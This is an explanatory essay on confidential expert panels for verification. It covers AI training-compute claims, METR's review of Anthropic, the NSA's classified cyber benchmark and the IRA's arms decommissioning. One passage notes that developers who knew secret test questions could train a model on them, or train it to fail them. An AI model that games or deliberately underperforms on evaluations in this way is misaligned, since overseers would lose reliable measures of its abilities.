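# Expert panels for sensitive verification evidence: access, custody and the release of conclusions

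## Why sensitive verification evidence goes to a small panel

Verification means checking whether a party's claim about its own conduct or systems is true. For some claims, the checker has to see material that its owner will not publish, such as the design of a warhead, the records of a chemical plant or the training logs of an AI model. One solution is to show the material to a few experts, who study it in confidence and publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Such panels have a long history in arms control and chemical weapons inspection, but AI companies have only recently begun to try them.

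The inspected party is the state, company or group whose conduct is in question, and it usually holds the evidence. A relying party is anyone, such as a rival government or an insurer, who has to act on the panel's finding without seeing that evidence.

### A claim about training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and laws already use it to decide which AI developers face requirements. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the EU's AI Act, which puts requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish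 conceded that releasing this one had a downside, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

If an agreement set a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, McCandlish's statement would be a claim of compliance, and outsiders would have little to check it against. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the figure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for one family of Claude models. The announcement led Nesov to halve the estimate of the hardware behind them, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Nesov still had to guess which models fell outside "most" and what kind of operation Anthropic had counted, which matters because chips do low-precision arithmetic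 at least twice as fast as the more precise kind. Nobody outside the company could say whether the new estimate was right.

The company's logs would settle it, but they would also reveal commercially sensitive information. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Nesov's revised guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. Six times 4.5 × 10¹¹ times 2.7 × 10¹³ is about 7.3 × 10²⁵, which is under the ceiling. The ceiling applies only to the product, but an inspector who checks it this way needs both factors, which are design decisions that competitors would very much like to know. The inspector could instead calculate compute from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the share of their top speed that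 they reached. That would expose how efficiently the company trains, and McCandlish said Anthropic believes it is more efficient than its peers. The inspector also has to rule out an unreported training run, so the logs have to cover everything else the chips were doing.

### What each side has to hide

Companies mostly want to protect trade secrets, but states also have military reasons for secrecy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which states believe that the openness they need to prove compliance will make them less secure. The nuclear test ban talks of early 1963 faced this problem. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban needed on-site inspections, which created opportunities for espionage. Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year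 and Washington asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts.

Inspectors and evaluators also have protected methods, which are ways of collecting or analysing evidence that they keep secret because disclosure would help evasion or reveal other secrets. If a company knows that inspectors compare its logs with the power drawn by one data-centre hall, it can run an undeclared job in another building. Test questions need secrecy for the same reason. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a set-up in which a developer and an evaluator agree on code and run it on the developer's private model and the evaluator's private test set, so that each learns only the final result.

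These interests conflict because a company about to open its logs wants to know exactly what the visitors will do with them, and the visitors prefer not to disclose this.

### Publication, assertion and national intelligence

There is a strong case for publishing all the evidence, because a hostile expert can then redo the analysis and find any mistakes, and a relying party need not trust anyone's reading of it. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used interviews and internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's main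 conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers cannot check whether another one fits better than METR's.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The defence, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints at length, was that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. The second reason seems right, and it would hold even if Anthropic cared nothing for profit. But an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted text could help other developers go faster and how much is ordinary commercial secrecy.

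Publishing a log also does not show that it is genuine or complete, and few readers could interpret it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details are both legitimately confidential and in need of expert judgement. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an owner who keeps a file confidential can still release it later.

The inspected party could instead publish no evidence and ask the public to trust it. Anthropic came close to this when it attributed a jump in the abilities of its model Mythos Preview to human research rather than to help from AI. It had interviewed the people involved, and in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it called their account its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". A company with something to hide could publish the same words.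 Anthropic seems to have recognized this, since it gave external reviewers more detail.

Public claims can mislead even when nobody lies. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. It judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", KSL reported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

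Governments can also gather evidence themselves. Harack and colleagues think satellite imagery and intelligence work are useful for learning broadly what another state is doing, such as its investment in chips and power, but of limited use for learning what the chips compute. A satellite can photograph a building large enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but the image would not show whether the run took place. Governments also have trouble sharing what they learn this way. A government that publishes its source may lose it, and if it withholds the source, everybody else again has only an unsupported assertion, from a government with its own stake in the answer. Small states and insurers have no satellites of their own.

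### Letting a few people look

The remaining option is to let someone see the evidence on everyone else's behalf. Financial auditors already work this way, and Brundage and colleagues want the same for the leading AI companies. The panel produces a sealed finding, which is a published conclusion whose supporting evidence stays confidential. The finding's characterisation is the wording, confidence levels and ranges the panel uses to state the result.

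The panel is small because each extra member could leak the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest going further with the most sensitive items and showing them to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Restricting access also means that fewer people check each other's work and that one bad appointment matters more.

Panels also differ in whom they answer to. A cleared panel has experts whom one government has vetted and authorised to see its secret material. A jointly trusted panel has experts whom opposing parties have both appointed or accepted. The difference matters when the aim is shared assurance, which means that opposing relying parties all find the same conclusion credible enough to act on.

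For now, people have to examine the evidence, though machines might one day do much of this work. These include information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show only a pre-agreed answer such as pass or fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware attractive where the parties struggle to find a third party they all trust, but it reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

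### How far a sealed finding should move a belief

A relying party that cannot see the evidence can still estimate what the finding is worth to it. The model here is simple, and its numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a real panel.

Suppose the relying party initially believes there is a 20% chance of a violation. If the process is sound, the panel reports a violation with probability d = 0.9 when there is one (the detection probability) and with probability f = 0.05 when there is none (the false-alarm probability). The unfaithful-report probability, q, is the relying party's estimate of the chance that the panel would report compliance whatever the truth, because somebody has compromised the panel or its evidence.

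Suppose first that q = 0 and there are 1,000 cases, 200 of which involve a violation. The panel catches 180 of these and clears 20. In the other 800, it wrongly reports a violation 40 times and clears 760. The panel therefore issues 780 findings of compliance, 20 of them wrong, so a finding of compliance lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to about 2.6%.

Now let q = 0.2, so that the panel reports compliance in a fifth of cases regardless of the evidence. Of the 200 violations, 40 pass automatically and the panel misses a tenth of the remaining 160, or 16, for a total of 56. Of the 800 innocent cases, 160 pass automatically and so do 95% of the remaining 640, or 608, for a total of 768. The probability of a violation after a finding of compliance is 56/(56 + 768), or about 6.8%.

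With q = 0.5, the same steps give 100 + 10 = 110 violations cleared and 400 + 380 = 780 innocent cases cleared, so violations make up 110/890, or about 12.4%, of all cleared cases.

| q | Violations cleared, of 200 | Innocent cases cleared, of 800 | Chance of a violation after a finding of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 56 | 768 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 110 | 780 | 12.4% |
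| 1 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

In general, with p for the starting belief, the answer is

p[1 − (1 − q)d] / ( p[1 − (1 − q)d] + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − q)f] ).

Suppose two governments read the same report. One chose the panel's members and puts q at 0. The other had no say and puts it at 0.5. The first then puts the chance of a violation at 2.6% and the second at 12.4%, and neither has made a mistake. If each would stay in the agreement only while that chance is below 5%, the first stays and the second leaves, so the report has not given them shared assurance. With these numbers, a government stays only if its q is below about 0.11.

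Better detection does little for the doubtful government. Raise d to a perfect 1 and its figure falls only from 12.4% to 11.4%. A mediocre panel with d = 0.6 that it trusted completely would get it down to 9.5%. (A second panel would also help, provided that the two do not fail together.)

A finding of violation, by contrast, raises both governments' estimates of the probability of a violation from 20% to about 82%. q cancels out because a compromised panel in this model never reports a violation. I would not rely on that asymmetry, because it comes from how the model defines q. An accused state may well believe that the panel set out to accuse it, and the model has no term for a false accusation made in bad faith.

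### Where d, f and q come from

A panel's work runs through appointment, access, custody, analysis, release and archive, and each stage bears on at least one of the three probabilities.

Appointment determines who sits on the panel and who chose and vetted them. The members' expertise raises d and lowers f, but appointment has a larger effect on q. For example, Anthropic invited METR in. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates supply access and tokens (here, paid use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. Two relying parties could reasonably assign different values to q based on these facts.

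Access determines what panel members may see, and it mostly sets d. A panel that may read only one data centre's logs will miss a run in another. If everyone knows about the gap, a relying party can lower d accordingly. If the inspected party has secretly steered the panel towards clean records, the problem falls under q. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers had worried that AI companies sway outside reviews by controlling access and limiting publication. Under the arrangement it describes, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

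Custody is control over evidence from collection to storage, with a record of who held it and whether anyone could have changed it. It mainly affects q, because a good enough forgery will lead even the best analyst to report compliance. Careless custody can also raise f, when somebody mixes up two files and an innocent party is blamed. AI auditing is currently weak at ruling out deception. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

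The panel's analysis of the evidence determines both d and f. A panel that calls a violation on slight discrepancies will catch more cheats (raising d) and accuse more innocent parties (raising f). A bias shared by honest, uncompromised experts also shifts both numbers.

The relying party hears only what is released after the panel has reached its conclusion. If the inspected party can soften or withhold an adverse finding, the relying party should raise its q even when it thinks well of every panel member. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. That right gives readers some protection against undisclosed edits.

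The archive holds the evidence and the panel's working papers after publication. It cannot improve the d or f of a finished job, but it can lower q in advance if the members and the inspected party expect someone else to compare the file one day with what the panel published.

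## Panels cleared by one government

A government that lets outside experts see its secrets usually clears them first. A security clearance is its formal decision that it can trust a person with secret material up to a given level. In the United States, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, debts, foreign contacts and past trouble with the law. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide using written guidelines on matters such as allegiance to the United States and ties to other countries.

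Even at their clearance level, members may read a file only if they have a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls the file agrees that their task requires it. This limits leaks, but it also lets an official outside the panel decide what the panel reads, and members cannot ask for a file they have never heard of. Suppose that in a third of violations the official leaves out the decisive file, without ill intent, and the panel finds nothing. The detection probability of 0.9 in the earlier example then falls to 0.6, the same as for the mediocre panel in that example.

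Members read the most sensitive material in secure rooms, without their phones, and leave their notes there. They sign an agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. People with access to intelligence usually must also submit what they write for government review before publishing.

The lifelong duty of secrecy kept C. Paul Robinson, a former head of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, from fully supporting an argument in public. At a Heritage Foundation event, transcribed in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), he described very small nuclear tests that the laboratories had wanted to keep in 1995. He argued that other countries could now run such tests undetected. That depends on how small the tests are, and he said he was not allowed to quote the number, "but trust me". The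 audience therefore could not check his claim, even though seventeen years had passed since 1995.

A clearance shows that the government granting it trusts the holder, but it is not evidence of expertise. A rival government may count it against holders, because the vetting selects for loyalty to the government that cleared them. That government can also withdraw the clearance, which would end many specialists' careers. Washington may therefore assign a low unfaithful-report probability (q) to a panel it has cleared, while Beijing assigns a high one. The public has no particular reason to share either estimate.

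### The 2012 review of the nuclear test ban

A cleared panel can still publish a good deal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions, and the US Senate declined to approve it in 1999. Ten years later the Obama administration wanted to seek approval again, so it asked the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the US National Academies, whether the country could keep its warheads reliable without testing them and whether secret tests by other states could be detected. Both answers depended partly on classified material.

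A committee of nine wrote the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), with help from a five-person subcommittee on seismology. Ellen Williams, the chief scientist of the oil company BP, chaired the committee. The other members included Bruce Tarter, who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, Richard Mies, who had led US Strategic Command, and Linton Brooks, who had headed the agency in charge of the nuclear weapons programme. According to the biographies the Council printed, six of the nine had worked for, advised or helped to govern a weapons laboratory. Five of the nine outside reviewers of the draft came from the weapons laboratories.

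People with these careers knew what to look for, which should have made the panel more likely to find a problem. But no other government was represented, so a Russian official would have seen a committee of American weapons experts assessing American warheads and Russian cheating.

The committee read the 2010 National Intelligence Estimate on the treaty, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment, along with other intelligence reports. It then wrote classified and public versions of its report. According to the preface, the findings and recommendations are identical in both, except in a few places where the public version paraphrases a classified passage. According to the summary in the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an earlier Academies review, in 2002, put additional detail and analysis in a classified annex.

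The findings on monitoring show how much a public version can convey. The treaty's International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of sensors whose data go to member states. The National Research Council found that its seismic stations could detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, unless the tester muffled the blast in a cavity. It defined detection as 90% confidence at enough stations to estimate a location. In the corresponding finding on the United States' own classified systems, the council gave no figure and called them "superior". Other governments can check the seismic finding against data they hold themselves, but they have to take the finding about the U.S. systems on trust.

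The committee found that secrecy may limit the diplomatic use of US monitoring. It valued the international network partly as a common baseline for discussing suspected violations when the United States does not want to share its own data.

Classification review also took a long time. The National Research Council finished its peer review in March 2011 and handed both versions to the agencies that had sponsored the study. The public version came out on 30 March 2012. The Arms Control Association's *NAS Report Builds Technical Case for CTBT Approval* says the declassification review took some 11 months. The committee updated data in the meantime, but some text and figures still dated from March 2011. By publication a presidential election was less than a year away, and the association, which supports the treaty, expected no opportunity in the Senate before 2013. Earlier publication would have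 given supporters another year to seek Senate action, though the Senate might still not have acted.

A good deal of criticism remained after the review, even though the sponsors included the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads and might be suspected of using the review to remove criticism. The National Research Council published findings that the warhead surveillance programme had not supplied the data that future assessments would need, and that the contract system for the weapons laboratories was a significant barrier to many of the report's objectives. These findings are fair evidence against heavy censorship, although an outsider cannot see whether any of the paraphrases softened a conclusion.

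The report's reception in Washington suggests that appointments mattered even among Americans with clearances. Robinson, who opposed the treaty, had little respect for the 2002 committee. Its chairman had been the president's lead advocate for the treaty, and Robinson said its membership looked like "a stacked deck". He thought the 2012 report was much better and, as one of its reviewers, noted that the published text differed quite a bit from the draft he had criticised. But he said the committee had wrongly assumed that a cheat would use its established test site, and that the intelligence community believed the exact opposite. The committee had read the intelligence estimate, but the public had no way to find out whether the committee or Robinson had represented the agencies' view correctly.

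### Executive Order 14409

The US government's new arrangements for reviewing AI models are much more secretive. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for access to models.

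A classified benchmark, or set of tests, measures what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model is covered. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

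The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. This access comes before the model's release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organisations get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

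Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period, and that Trump called off the signing because he feared it would slow American companies down. In the same article, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, points out that only the access is voluntary. A company can keep its model from the government, but it cannot refuse the label or contest a benchmark it is not allowed to see.

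The opposite worry is that too few models will go through the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers aware of this may not feel entirely free to decline.

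Even outsiders who trusted the NSA would need a result, and the order does not require so much as a sealed finding. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. An insurer or a foreign government could not use an undisclosed review to update its estimate of the risk. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

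### What came out after the August deadline

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The Next Web reported that the official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order had made the benchmark and the threshold secret but had not designated the framework itself as classified.

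Some details reached the press anyway. According to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The companies under review therefore helped to shape rules that the public could not read. Smaller developers were also at a disadvantage, because a company outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". CBS News reported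 no government account of the result.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued in federal court in Washington, as Berg (2026) reported in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The defendants are two White House offices and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the plaintiff's case, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This claim goes further than the text of the order, which leaves the release decision with the developer, but the text does not show how the government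 uses the framework in practice.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release any part of them separately. An index sent with the letter describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the entries.

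| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; presidential, deliberative or legal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Presidential, deliberative or legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

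The index discloses little, but it shows that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, the government had begun telling companies which partners could have early access. The government also cited the draft order as the record that covers its legal authority, and did not claim that disclosing that record would harm national security. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

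### One agency as author and judge

The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, using a standard the NSA helped write. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside experts to catch errors. A benchmark's designers might not think to test for a dangerous skill, and the same people would then certify the model's score. The director must consult other agencies, but they have no veto and may know less about hacking than the NSA does.

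The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. A suspicious developer might wonder whether the NSA applied the label because the model is dangerous or because it is useful. If the threshold is secret, nobody outside can check that the NSA held two competing companies to the same one.

The NSA has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers had the questions, they could train a model on them, or train it to fail them, and the score would no longer measure its abilities. Publishing the tests could also expose unfixed software flaws or reveal which kinds of attack worry the agency most.

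The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it, but the leading companies will learn a lot about it anyway. Whenever a verdict comes with an assessment, they can see whether a given level of skill was enough, and after a few models they could probably narrow the threshold to a small range. It would then remain hidden mainly from the public and from newcomers. The NSA could partly address this by giving the congressional intelligence committees a dated copy of the threshold before each round of tests, so that members could see whether it had changed without its being made public.

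Keeping the tests secret does not justify withholding how many models the government has reviewed or how it handles a company's data, since disclosing these would not reveal any test questions. The government has more reason to withhold a list of trusted partners, which might help attackers choose targets, but it could still publish its criteria for choosing partners.

### Research centres as assessors

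Liu's proposal would keep the benchmark secret but increase the number of people who can read it. The Department of Defense would designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Private institutions run these centres mainly for the government; examples are MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

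Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services after a third party assesses them. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder problem, since the government has a model for at most 30 days.

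This would improve on the present arrangement because an assessor could run the benchmark on models whose abilities are well understood and count how often it gives the wrong answer. That count would give the first outside estimate of the benchmark's detection and false-alarm probabilities. There is some precedent for letting outsiders examine the NSA's work, since the government had five cryptographers review a classified NSA cipher in 1993.

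The centres would be independent of the AI companies, but much less so of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The NSA also sponsors one of the four centres that Liu names, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre's staff may be quite capable of telling the agency that a test is bad, but a foreign government would hardly regard them as outsiders.

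A committee like the one that reviewed the test ban would be more independent, because the National Academies choose the committee's members and publish under their own name. It could not review each model, because the model would no longer be at the frontier after a year of classification review. But it might review the benchmark every few years and publish whatever it could about the error rates.

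### The testing centre and the White House

The United States already had a civilian unit that tested AI models and published the results, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the new order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

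In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House under a White House plan. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to the people who make AI decisions.

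On 8 November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that its findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director.

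The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks.

The move may well have the practical purpose the White House official gave. A testing unit is not much use if it cannot get its warnings to the people in charge, and the Associated Press does not report that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal reporting line leaves few records of who asked for what. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments months earlier, so outsiders could not compare its findings before and after the change.

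## Panels accepted by opposing sides

For the US and Chinese governments to both act on a panel's finding, each probably needs a say in who sits on the panel. The rules for sharing that choice determine how easily either government can block, delay or capture the panel.

### Ways to choose a joint panel

A panel can be appointed the way arbitrators often are, with each side naming the same number of members and the two sides or their nominees then agreeing on a chair. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which dates from 1981, uses a similar method, in which each government names three of the nine members and those six choose the other three. Either side can block such a panel by naming nobody, or delay it by rejecting every candidate for chair, so the rules need to set a deadline and let an outsider fill any seat still empty after it. The two sides' nominees often split evenly in a vote,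 so anyone trying to control the panel needs to win over only the chair. The nominees may also tell their own governments what they have seen, which is a serious drawback when the evidence is secret.

With mutual vetoes, a third party draws up a list of candidates and each side strikes off the people it will not accept. This keeps out anyone either side thinks is biased, but a party with something to hide can also use its vetoes to remove the best people. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency said it had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. Such a loss would lower the detection probability d even if all the remaining inspectors were honest. Unlimited vetoes can also hold up a panel indefinitely. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring states to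 object in advance, so a state that has received notice of an inspection can no longer strike anyone from that team.

Opposing sides may find it easier to agree on experts from neutral countries. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a supervisory commission of four "neutral nations". One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist states. Each side therefore had two members it accepted, but there was no fifth member to break a tie. After communism fell in Europe, North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. A neutral country's government can also recall its nationals or give in to pressure from a larger trading partner. Neutral experts on frontier AI may be especially hard to find, because many specialists have worked for an American or Chinese company or hope to.

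A standing international staff is harder to block in a particular case, because its members are already in post when the dispute begins. Governments can still delay its work by paying their contributions late, and staff who expect to return to a government career may be careful about whom they offend. The easiest way to gain control of such a staff is to control who leads it. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not return to the post.

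### The commission in Northern Ireland

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for almost three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Its weapons became a central issue in the peace talks of the 1990s. Unionists, who want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, did not want to share power with Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, while the IRA was armed. The IRA refused to do anything that looked like surrender.

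The British and Irish governments set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD). Under their *Agreement on Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (1997), they jointly appointed its members and paid its costs, but the commission worked independently. Its tasks included observing, verifying and auditing the disposal of arms. Members and staff could disclose what they learned only with the commission's authority. This gave the commission formal control over what to release, though in practice it also needed the IRA's continued cooperation.

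All the members were foreigners. John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, led the commission. He served with Brigadier Tauno Nieminen of Finland and an American diplomat, first Donald Johnson and later Andrew Sens.

The commission only partly met the aim of being "acceptable to all parties", a phrase that IICD's *Initial Report* quotes from an earlier international report. By the time of the *Initial Report*, the commission had met eight of the ten parties in the talks. It had also invited the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and the smaller UK Unionist Party, but had not yet met either. The DUP later became the largest unionist party, so the party relying on the panel's conclusions whose doubts mattered most had stayed away from the panel at the start.

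The IRA had no formal veto over the commission's members, but disarmament was voluntary, so it could stop the process by breaking off contact. The Irish Times' *On and off the table* reported that it did so in early 2005.

Having two governments in charge may have prevented at least one concession. *The McGuigan Killing* (2015), a critical post on the blog The Broken Elbow, quotes the former US envoy Mitchell Reiss on a late request by the Sinn Féin leader, Gerry Adams. In July 2005, Adams asked that the IRA be allowed to keep some weapons for defence against dissident members. By Reiss's account, London agreed, Dublin refused and Adams gave way.

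### The ban on forensic tests

A gun can carry evidence of an old murder, and few people would hand one over if it might lead to a prosecution. The *Northern Ireland Arms Decommissioning Act 1997* therefore kept decommissioned weapons, and information from them, out of criminal trials unless the accused wanted to use them. It also barred anyone who received a weapon from testing it to find out who had been near it, where it had been, or when and where it was made. Ireland's *Decommissioning Act, 1997* contains a similar ban on testing. Both laws allowed tests to establish whether an item was explosive, how much explosive there was and whether it was safe, as well as tests to investigate later crimes.

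A panel checking whether the IRA had handed over all its arms would want to know whether they included its recent purchases. Reporters asked about guns smuggled from Florida in 1999 at a press conference in September 2005, according to *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), in Ulster University's CAIN archive. Tauno Nieminen, a member of the commission, had seen some very modern weapons but could not say when they were made. He and John de Chastelain, the commission's chairman, had handled every weapon, but de Chastelain said the law did not allow them to take serial numbers. With those numbers, someone could have looked for the same guns in American sales records.

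### The dispute over photographs

The IRA had put arms "beyond use" three times by October 2003, and each time the commission published very little about the arms. The third time, de Chastelain had promised the IRA confidentiality, so he could describe them only as light, medium and heavy. David Trimble, who then led the largest unionist party, found this inadequate and halted a planned political deal the same day.

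In December 2004 the British and Irish governments published a compromise that included a draft statement for the commission to issue (British and Irish Governments, 2004). Two clergymen, nominated by the governments, would attend as observers and confirm that the commission's inventory was a true record. The commission would also photograph the weapons. The governments and the parties would see the photographs when the work was finished, and the public would see them when a new power-sharing government took office, scheduled for March 2005.

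Under the draft, the commission was to announce that the IRA's representative had promised the photographs. But in a statement that week, the IRA (2004) accepted only the clergymen. It accused the DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, of wanting photographs to humiliate it, and said this "was never possible". Murphy (2004), the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told the House of Commons that transparency was the one issue still unresolved, and that it was "about more than photographs".

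The photographs could have helped an outside expert judge the number and age of the rifles pictured, but they could not have shown that the IRA had no others. They would still have been the only evidence that the DUP could examine for itself and show to its voters.

### The finding of September 2005

The IRA announced the end of its armed campaign in July 2005, and the last round of decommissioning took place in September. The three commissioners worked from six in the morning until late at night, counting and weighing arms. They knew of no photographs. According to an account published by the Open University, the witness the DUP would have preferred was also absent.

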